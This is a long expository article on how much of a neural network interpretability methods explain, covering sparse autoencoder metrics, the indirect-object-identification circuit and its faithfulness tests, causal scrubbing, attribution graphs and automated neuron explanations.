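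The two scores can also conflict for the same reconstruction, because variance explained weighs an error by its size and loss recovered weighs it by its effect on predictions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts that one researcher found an autoencoder's errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. So an error's size doesn't determine how much harm it does, though larger errors tend to do more. Gao and colleagues found a regular relation between reconstruction error and loss across autoencoders of different sizes, as long as the number of active features stayed the same.

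Bricken and colleagues could have deleted every feature's label without changing the accuracy of the reconstruction or the loss recovered, because neither score uses the labels. They suggested a stricter test, in which someone replaces the activations with the values that a reader of the labels would predict. But they estimated that, with 100,000 features, a straightforward version would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens at 2023 prices, and a proper test would need many passages.

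### Converting loss into compute

Gao and colleagues thought it more natural to ask how much compute someone would need to train an ordinary model with the same loss. This works because loss falls fairly predictably as compute grows, though very slowly. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. For our example:

share of compute = (3.2 / 3.0)^(−1/0.05) = (3.2 / 3.0)^(−20) ≈ 0.275

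The reconstruction that recovers 95% of the loss therefore performs only as well as a model trained with about 27.5% of the compute. That figure is sensitive to the scaling exponent, and would be 52% if the exponent were −0.1.

The same curve shows how GPT-4 could get both 98.2% when measured by loss recovered and 10% when measured by compute. A model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss about 12% higher, 3.37 instead of 3.0. For a loss of 3.37 to count as 98.2% recovered, zeroing would have to raise the loss to about 23. A model that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5. These are not GPT-4's real numbers, but they suggest that the zeroed model was a very low baseline, probably worse than random guessing.

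A small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in training compute. On our curve, a 1% higher loss is equivalent to training with 18% less compute. The 2.9% rise that inneratom-ai reported would, on the same curve, put the model level with one trained with 56% of the compute.

Whether to score a reconstruction by comparing it to a smaller model with the same loss depends on what the score is for. The comparison is useful for explaining what makes a large model better than a smaller one, since the difference between them lies in the last few hundredths of loss. But loss is an average, so GPT-4 with a reconstructed layer may still answer questions that a smaller model with the same loss gets wrong, or fail at things the smaller model does easily.

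Both scores also concern one layer at a time. Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at a single point, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) knew of no public attempt to apply such methods to every set of activations in a model when they reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. If someone did, the errors would presumably build up.

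### The figures of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues studied a very simple language model, with one layer and 512 neurons. Their main autoencoder extracted 4,096 features, which preserved 79% of the loss reduction that the neurons provided. Another, with 131,072 features and a weaker penalty on using them, preserved 94.5%. They advised readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt", partly because some features might still have had more than one meaning. But removing features had the effects they expected from the features' labels, and they took this as evidence that the 79% was meaningful. An autoencoder trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights found many features for single tokens but few others they could interpret.

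The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. All three explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

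About 65% of the 34 million features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% and 2% for the smaller autoencoders. That leaves about 12 million features in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead features by changing how training starts and adding a term to the training loss that reactivates them. Only 7% of the 16 million features in their GPT-4 autoencoder were dead.

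Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders' reconstructions lowered GPT-2 Small's performance by 10% when the autoencoders were trained on text for the task at hand, and by 40% when they were trained on general text. Sharkey and colleagues judged that reconstruction errors were still too large, so it was unclear how well the features represent the model.

Since then, researchers have changed the method and the tests. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does to the signal as well as what the signal contains. A crosscoder can rebuild the activations of many layers from a single set of features. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cover both tools and their use in tracing circuits, and propose judging explanations on five dimensions.

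Some newer tests start from a list of things that a good set of features should include. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a text is positive or negative, and checked how well the best single feature could do each one. Engels and colleagues describe a study that used board-game models, for which researchers know in advance what the features should be and can count the share that an autoencoder finds. Researchers have no such list for ordinary language, and the results have been mixed. Sharkey and colleagues report that one feature identified acceptable sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels, but that for most concepts people want to use, no small set of features is enough to identify the concept. For instance, autoencoders trained on general text usually lack good features for a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, while those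 trained on chats have them.

### What is in the unexplained remainder?

Researchers call the variance that an autoencoder fails to explain its "dark matter". If it consisted only of features that the autoencoder had no room for, larger autoencoders would eventually remove it. Gao and colleagues found signs that they would not. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4, they fitted this formula to the share of variance left unexplained, where n is the number of features and k the number active at a time:

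unexplained share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't depend on n, the total number of features. With 32 active features it comes to about 20%, so by this formula an autoencoder would leave at least that much of the variance unexplained no matter how many features it had. The researchers had not expected such a floor. One possible explanation they mention is that part of the activations is unstructured noise.

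Engels and colleagues studied the errors autoencoders make when reconstructing a model's activations. They took autoencoders that others had trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, ran them on about 247,000 tokens of text, and recorded the difference between the real and reconstructed activations for each token. Then they used linear regression to try to predict these errors from the real activations, fitting it on 150,000 tokens and testing it on the rest.

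The regression predicted the errors surprisingly well, typically accounting for about half of their variation, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders. It also predicted the size of the errors, with over 90% accuracy in many cases. Pure noise would not be predictable in this way. The autoencoders were consistently missing certain directions in the activations, and the larger ones left big errors on mostly the same tokens as the smaller ones.

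They called the part of the error that the regression could predict "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In the middle layers of the Gemma models, adding features while keeping the number active at a time roughly constant reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Suppose a small autoencoder explains 80% of the variance, and the other 20% is half linear error and half nonlinear. A larger one might cut the linear error from 10% to 5% and so explain 85%. If the nonlinear 10% never shrinks, no autoencoder of this kind can explain more than 90%. In some other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall a little as the autoencoders grew, though the researchers had too few autoencoders to be sure.

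Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points harder to interpret. These modest differences fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but they don't show what it contains instead.

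The nonlinear error matters to the model's predictions about as much, for its size, as the rest of the error. The researchers tested this by adding one part of the error back to the reconstruction and measuring the model's loss. Each part restored roughly as much performance as its size would suggest.

Attempts to reduce this error have had limited success. A slower, more careful way of choosing which features to activate cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and barely reduced the nonlinear part. Features from earlier parts of the model did better, predicting up to about 10% of an autoencoder's total error. The researchers concluded that larger autoencoders may not be the only or best way to explain more of a model.

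Adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction would raise the variance explained without helping people understand the model any better. The prediction relies on a large table of numbers that uses every activation on every token, and nobody has said what any of those numbers mean.

### Rare features and missing features

A language model trained on a wide range of text learns about many things that rarely come up. Learning a feature that is active on one token in a million barely improves an autoencoder's average score, and the feature takes up as much room as one for a common word. According to Engels and colleagues, Templeton's team found that whether an autoencoder learned features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods depended predictably on how often those things appeared.

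In a hypothetical model with a million features, the second most common feature is active half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Each feature contributes equally to the model's performance whenever it is active. The thousand most common features then account for 52% of the total contribution. The next 9,000 add 16 percentage points, as do the next 90,000 and the last 900,000. A researcher who had extracted the 100,000 most common features would report 84% coverage while missing nine-tenths of the features.

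The formula for GPT-4 predicts that, with 32 features active at a time, an autoencoder with 1 million features would leave about 36% of the variance unexplained, and one with 16 million would leave about 30%. More features could remove about 10 of those 30 percentage points, and the other 20 are the floor. Removing half of those 10 points would take about 70 times as many features, or more than a billion. That figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates well beyond anything the researchers trained. They did find that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

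We can't tell from loss recovered which features are missing, so Anthropic's researchers looked for some that ought to be there. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet listed every London borough, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. The researchers searched the autoencoder with 34 million features for one corresponding to each borough. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, according to a passage copied into the online thread *extracting interpretable features from claude 3 sonnet*. London has 32 boroughs, so about 13 had no corresponding feature. The researchers took this as evidence that their features did not fully describe what the model represents.

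This test's strength is that the list of boroughs does not depend on the autoencoder. The model's answers show that it knows the boroughs, and anyone can count how many have a feature. A missing feature is harder to interpret. The model might represent a borough by a combination of other features, such as one for London and one for a nearby landmark, in which case the autoencoder would still have captured the knowledge. Or the researchers might have overlooked a feature among the millions. A later posting of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes exploring features at this scale as an open problem.

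A larger autoencoder doesn't keep all the features of a smaller one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* takes 22 safety-related features that Anthropic listed for its 1-million-feature autoencoder and finds only 7 of them, in some related form, among those listed for the 34-million-feature version. It concludes that the method doesn't reliably find the same features. This matters when checking a model for signs of deception, because the autoencoder may have left out a feature that is rare but important.

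Part of the explanation may be that features split. When Bricken and colleagues increased the number of features from 512 to 4,096, one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. In an even larger autoencoder, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. So a feature that seems to have vanished from a larger autoencoder may have split into several narrower ones.

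Splitting also makes it hard to say what share of a model's features anyone has found. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited autoencoder would return an ideal set of features, which smaller autoencoders summarize. They had some evidence that features are more than products of the method, since autoencoders trained on two separately trained models found closely matching features for Arabic script, with a correlation of 0.91. But nobody knows how large the ideal set is or whether the splitting ever stops, and if it doesn't, there is no total from which to calculate the share found.

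### Decomposing the weights

A complete list of features, like a complete list of named neurons, can leave out the steps that connect them. The weights carry out those steps, but Sharkey and colleagues complain that research on network internals has concentrated on activations and largely neglected the weights.

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed for any one input. For example, a network might multiply its first input by 2 and its second by 3, then add the results. We can separate these two multiplications by splitting the weights (2, 3) into (2, 0) and (0, 3). When the second input is 0, removing (0, 3) doesn't change the answer. We could also split the weights into (1, 1) and (1, 2), which have the same sum, but then the network would need both parts whenever either input was nonzero.

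Another approach is to train networks to be easier to take apart, for example by forcing most of their weights to be zero. Such attempts had a poor record when Sharkey and colleagues reviewed them in early 2025. Models designed to have cleaner activations usually performed worse than ordinary ones, and superposition often returned.

A decomposition of the weights would need a different score from the one used for an autoencoder. The parts add up to the whole network by design, so they always cover 100% of the weights. A researcher would have to report how many parts the network needs for a typical input, how much its loss rises when the other parts are removed, and how many of the needed parts have a known function.

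## How much of one behaviour does a circuit account for?

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. It should show the steps that a list of features or neurons leaves out, but only for one narrow task. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, a circuit in GPT-2 small that kept 87% of the model's performance at choosing between two names. Two years later, another group repeated the test with small changes in procedure, and in one version the same circuit's typical score was well above 100%.

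### Finding a circuit by ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on a different text. If the behaviour gets worse, the part was contributing to it.

Many parts of these circuits are attention heads. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates layers of attention heads with layers of neurons called MLPs. The MLPs process each token separately, while an attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, the head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the ones with large weights.

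Researchers usually search for a circuit backwards from the output. They ablate the connections into the final prediction, keep the ones that affect it, and then look for whatever feeds those. The ACDC algorithm automates this by cutting every connection whose ablation changes the score by less than a chosen threshold, but it has to run the model once for each connection it tests. Barez and colleagues describe a faster method that estimates the importance of all the connections from two runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights. Its estimates can miss effects that depend on several connections at once.

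### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They made their test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

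The proposed explanation has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Different attention heads carry out each step. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the last position in the sentence, mostly by indicating where the first "John" is. Name mover heads at the last position could copy either name, but this signal makes them copy "Mary" instead of "John".

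The researchers checked these roles separately. The three name movers gave an average of 59% of their attention to the right name. When the researchers fed a name directly through the part of a name mover that does the copying, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that make the right answer less likely, and speculated that these keep the model from being badly wrong when it makes a mistake.

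The complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so Wang and colleagues also counted pairs of a head and a position. The circuit includes 1.1% of those pairs.

To test the circuit, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value.

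Their criterion, which they called faithfulness, is that the circuit on its own should perform the task as well as the whole model does. But the percentage of the model's performance that the circuit keeps depends on the scale. The circuit's logit difference of 3.10 means odds of about 22 to 1, which is 63% of the whole model's 35 to 1. The probability of choosing Mary over John is 97.2% for the whole model and 95.7% for the circuit, so on that scale the circuit keeps 98%.

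The 87% also depends on 12 layers of neurons outside the circuit, the MLPs, which the researchers left running but did not study. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

GPT-2 small was already tiny by the standards of 2022, but researchers still use the task as a test case because they know so much about it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right. Wang and colleagues found that it prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The lower figure presumably counts only sentences where the model ranks the right name above every other token, including words like "the".

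### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers to check whether they had overlooked any copies of them. To their surprise, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over the copying. They added eight of these to the circuit.

A faithfulness test can't detect backup mechanisms. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do the whole job, a circuit containing only one of them would be 100% faithful. Anyone relying on that circuit would wrongly expect the model to fail if that mechanism were disabled.

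Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. To test it, they disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and compared the results. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall by the same amount in both, whichever heads they disable. In the example with two mechanisms, disabling the first would leave the circuit unable to do the task, while the model would still do it perfectly.

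Even 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so the researchers could test only a few. The circuit passed the completeness tests in which they disabled heads chosen at random or a whole class, such as the name movers, because it and the model still gave similar results. They then searched for the worst case by building sets one head at a time, always adding the head that most widened the gap between the circuit and the model. The circuit failed this test, with a gap that reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. That this matches the faithfulness score is a coincidence. The worst sets mixed heads of different classes, and the researchers couldn't say why these sets mattered.

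A simpler circuit, with no backup heads and none of the heads that push against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit came within 0.46. The simpler circuit was less complete in the random and class-by-class tests, but a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the larger one.

The third criterion, minimality, requires every part of the circuit to contribute something. Because backup parts can hide a head's contribution, the researchers could disable some other heads before measuring its effect. For every head, they found a case in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. But a later paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, reports that two of the published circuits it examined could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well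 they matched the model.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find sentences that would confuse the model. If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should do worse when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. They admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. They also didn't fully understand why the sentences confused the model, since the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which they hadn't expected from the circuit.

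### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns an explanation into a series of swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Suppose a network receives three numbers. One hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C are irrelevant.

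If this is right, A should do the same thing for (5, 6, 7) as for (8, 0, 4), because both begin with a number greater than 3. The experimenter can therefore run the network on the first input but take A's activation from the second. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, making every swap the hypothesis permits with randomly chosen replacements. The experimenter then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

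Redwood's researchers used activations from other inputs instead of zeros or averages because these test more directly whether a part is irrelevant. Calling a part irrelevant usually means that it carries no useful information about the current input. Later parts may still rely on its activation being in the usual range, so a zero could disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. An activation from another input is realistic but carries information about the wrong input.

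Redwood applied the method to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it. The induction head then finds a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies that token.

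*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the test on a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. On tokens chosen because induction is often useful there, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received their input from an unrelated text. The score is the share of this 0.053 difference that a hypothesis recovers.

The standard account makes a claim about what each induction head searches for, what the earlier tokens offer for it to match, and what it copies. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference. All together, they recovered only 35%. The researchers then relaxed the hypothesis in stages:

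| What the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Only what the standard account allows | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 62% |
| The same, but matching on the last three tokens | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads working normally when the model searches and matches | 91% |
| Matching on three tokens, with three of those heads treated as if they mostly looked at the current token when the model searches | 86% |

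The researchers preferred a hypothesis that scored 86% to the highest-scoring one, at 91%. The 91% version lets four heads work normally without explaining what they do, while the 86% version makes a definite claim about some of that behaviour. A hypothesis could score 100% without explaining anything if it permitted no swaps.

In every row, the combined score is within about two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. If scores also multiplied in longer explanations, ten steps that each recovered 95% would together recover about 60%. Explanations of complicated behaviour may therefore need very accurate steps to get even a moderate score.

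An explanation's score under causal scrubbing still includes the contribution of parts the explanation doesn't mention. When Variengien, one of the discoverers of the name circuit, applied the method to that circuit, he left all the MLPs running on every path because the original paper had made no claims about them. The method also checks only whether a part distinguishes the right groups of inputs, and Redwood's researchers acknowledge that some wrong hypotheses would pass.

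### The same circuit, other scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the name circuit again, varying how they measured its faithfulness. They also found that no two of seven earlier studies had used quite the same procedure.

Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although their hypothesis was about connections, such as the one from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the scores rose substantially. At the token positions given in the original circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because this version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

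The score fell when the replacement activations came from individual sentences instead of an average, and when the ablation covered every token position. It was higher for sentences that mention the names in the order John, Mary, John than for those with Mary first, and it rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the average activations.

The score also depended on whether the averaging or the percentage came first. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the whole model, or 89%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores this way on real sentences. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the whole model gives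 the two names nearly equal logits, so that the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

Averaging also hides how badly the circuit does on individual sentences. If the whole model's logit difference is the same on two sentences, and the circuit scores 175% on one and 25% on the other, the average is 100%. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread in scores and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences. They recommend reporting the worst case as well.

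A few of these procedures are, in their view, simply wrong. For example, someone who describes a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections. But often there is no single right procedure. In GPT-2 small, some mechanism has to determine that the next word should be a name. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences leaves that mechanism intact, because all the sentences call for a name. Replacing them with zeros destroys it. So a researcher who wants the circuit to include that mechanism should use zeros, and one who only wants to know how the model picks between the names should use averages.

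Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers whose right explanation was known in advance, because a program had translated a known algorithm directly into their weights, without training. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and it has a connection that carries nothing useful except each character's position. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another input preserves this information, and the connection belongs in the circuit only if the ablation uses zeros instead. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that used activations from other inputs, but had scored them against the circuit for zeros, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit for activations from other inputs, all three were perfect.

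In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such choices can even reverse the ranking of two explanations. They study explanations that identify the important parts of a model's input, such as words in a text, but their argument carries over to circuits fairly well. One criterion measures how little the model's prediction falls when only the chosen words are kept, and another measures how much it falls when those words are deleted.

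For example, suppose a model starts every film review at a 20% chance of being positive. It adds 50 percentage points if the review contains "wonderful", "superb" or both, and 20 if it contains "recommend". A review with all three words gets 90%. One explanation of this prediction is the word "wonderful", and another is "recommend". With only "wonderful" left, the model gives 70%, and with only "recommend" left, 40%, so "wonderful" is the better explanation by the first criterion. But deleting "wonderful" changes nothing, because "superb" is still there, while deleting "recommend" lowers the prediction to 70%, so "recommend" is better by the second criterion.

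Measuring more carefully would not settle this, because both results are exact. The criteria measure different things about the same model, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing between them is not a neutral decision about measurement. They want whoever makes the choice to justify it by the explanation's purpose. US law, for instance, requires a bank that refuses someone a loan to state its principal reasons, and the law's purpose limits what can count as a faithful answer. The name circuit has the same problem as the film review. Its name movers copy the name, but disabling them reduces the logit difference by only 5% because the backup heads take over.

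### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that traces the steps behind a single response. It uses a replacement model, which replaces the MLPs with features and keeps the original attention heads. Each feature is computed from the input to one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. Barez and colleagues explain that the method then calculates the direct influence of each active feature on the others and on the response. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features that people can try to label.

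The replacement model has two versions. The full version runs on features alone and makes mistakes. The local version, which researchers use for the graph, adds the difference between the features' output and the real MLPs' output at every layer. It then matches the original model exactly on the prompt being studied, but the corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

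Anthropic's researchers score a graph by how much of it avoids the error nodes. Their completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or from the words of the prompt, weighted by each node's influence on the response. Their replacement score, a harder test, is the share of the influence on the response that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. If three successive steps each get 80% of their input from features and 20% from errors, the completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Like loss recovered, neither score uses the features' labels.

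The researchers reportedly got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure can't be compared with Wang and colleagues' 87%, because it is a share of prompts, and the researchers both chose the prompts and judged whether they were satisfied. The figure does include failures, which many reports of successful circuits leave out. Even a satisfying graph may cover only part of what happened, since the method keeps the original attention patterns and doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

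Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tries the method on a task that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number greater than 11. The earlier study had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained 589,824 features for the model, with a token accuracy of 59%, which presumably means the full replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 59% of the time. Goodfire describes this as consistent with Anthropic's results.

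The graph contained features that respond to large numbers in dates, and others for prices and measurements. But when the team changed the starting year, the top-ranked feature kept favouring much the same years. It could promote 62 as an end date for a war that began in 90, which the neurons in the earlier explanation would have suppressed. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14. The team had selected its features using the single prompt with 1711, so the graph may partly explain that prompt and not how the model compares years in general. (Several different circuits can fit the same behaviour, so the two explanations could also both be partly right.)

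### Shared tests and simpler networks

Researchers can't tell from scores which method finds better circuits if each group chooses its own ablation, metric and prompts. MIB, a 2025 benchmark, addresses this by providing a fixed set of tasks on which to compare methods. It combines faithfulness scores across tasks and settings, as Barez and colleagues describe. This makes the comparison fairer, but Miller and colleagues' argument implies that a method can rank first on such a benchmark partly because its ablation matches the one used for scoring.

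OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are forced to zero, so each neuron has few connections and a researcher has fewer paths to check. According to Barez and colleagues, this training produces more neurons with a single meaning and much smaller circuits, but it is unstable and hard to scale up. The circuits also explain only the sparse network, and a large commercial model trained in the usual way may do the same task differently.

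### Behavioural coverage

In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, but they cite no study for this figure. They also propose standard definitions for the scores. Sufficiency is the circuit's performance on its own divided by the whole model's, which is how Wang and colleagues got 87%. Necessity is the share of performance lost by ablating only the circuit. They recommend comparing both scores with the results for the same number of randomly chosen parts, since ablating almost any large part of a model does some damage.

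Another of their scores, behavioural coverage, counts the inputs on which a circuit matters:

effect on an input = performance of the intact model − performance with the circuit ablated

behavioural coverage = share of inputs for which |effect| ≥ τ

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't count, and τ is the smallest effect that the researcher considers meaningful. Suppose ablating a circuit lowers the logit difference by 3.5, 3, 1 and 0.4 on four sentences, and raises it by 0.6 on a fifth. The coverage is 80% with τ at 0.5, 40% with τ at 2, and 100% with τ at 0.3. With τ at 0, even a circuit that did nothing would cover every input.

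Coverage can show that a circuit works on only some sentences, which an average can hide. But the threshold only determines whether an effect is large enough to count, so a circuit responsible for a tenth of the model's performance on every sentence could have 100% coverage. The fifth sentence in the example counts as covered at τ = 0.5 even though the model did better without the circuit.

Parts that the model needs for almost everything can also score highly. The first MLP in GPT-2 small is the only one whose removal alone seriously harmed performance on the name task, so it probably has high coverage of that task. Yet Wang and colleagues never worked out what it does. Barez and colleagues therefore add a specificity score, which divides a part's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others, which the researcher also has to choose.

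## What share of a network's neurons can be given a meaning?

A circuit covers one narrow behaviour, and nobody has a list of everything a large language model can do. Its neurons are easy to list, however, so a researcher can count how many have a role she can describe. GPT-2 XL, for example, has exactly 307,200 neurons. It is harder to decide when a description is good enough to count.

### Explaining a neuron and checking the explanation

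In 2023, Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a few passages that most activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, with the activation beside each token, and asked for a short explanation, such as "references to films". GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of new passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activity, and 0 if there is no such relation.

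The well-known figure of 1.7% is the share of neurons whose explanation scored above 0.7 (5,203 neurons). A correlation of 0.7 means that the guesses account for about half the variance. The cut-off is arbitrary, and at 0.9 only 189 neurons would have passed.

The scores also depended on the choice of text. The test passages included both random text and text known to activate the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, only 732 neurons, or 0.2%, scored above 0.7. Cammarata therefore calls the 1.7% the result of "our most generous measure".

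A neuron could fail this test even if GPT-4 had found the right explanation. Suppose a neuron is active on three tokens out of ten, with activations of 10, 2 and 1, and the explanation picks out exactly those three. If GPT-4 predicts 10 for each of those and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.67, just below the cut-off. So a low score could mean that the explanation was wrong, GPT-4 was bad at predicting activations from it, or the neuron had no short description.

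### Superposition

Many researchers believed that most neurons had no short description, because of superposition, in which several features share the same neurons.

Two neurons can represent three features if the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with 0. When only the first feature is active, the activations are 1 and 0, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the later neurons correctly output 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are active together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the outputs are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both active features appear at half their strength. This error does little harm if the features seldom occur together.

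The second of these two neurons is positive for one feature and negative for another. The network would work equally well if the features swapped directions, so features that share a neuron need not be related. If large networks work like this, a researcher who looks at one neuron at a time will see several features mixed together, and will have to separate them with something like a sparse autoencoder before she can study them.

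### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata helped to popularise this view and now thinks it was mostly wrong. In an October 2026 essay, he revisits the evidence that had persuaded him, which came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he co-wrote had presented it as a textbook example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things.

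In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes looking again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and spending a few seconds asking what single thing the neuron might detect. He decided it was a V shape, since a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both taper to a point.

The new label also fits cases that "cats and cars" would not have predicted. The neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, and Hindustan Times adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it. These cases matter because people can find something in common between almost any two things, so a label that covered only cats and cars would be weak. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still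 detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If it responds more to cats and cars than to other objects with the same outline, the shape is only part of its description.

The same 2020 paper contained the circuit that first suggested superposition. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Such storage is useful only if later neurons do recover the feature, as they do in the example with three features. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way.

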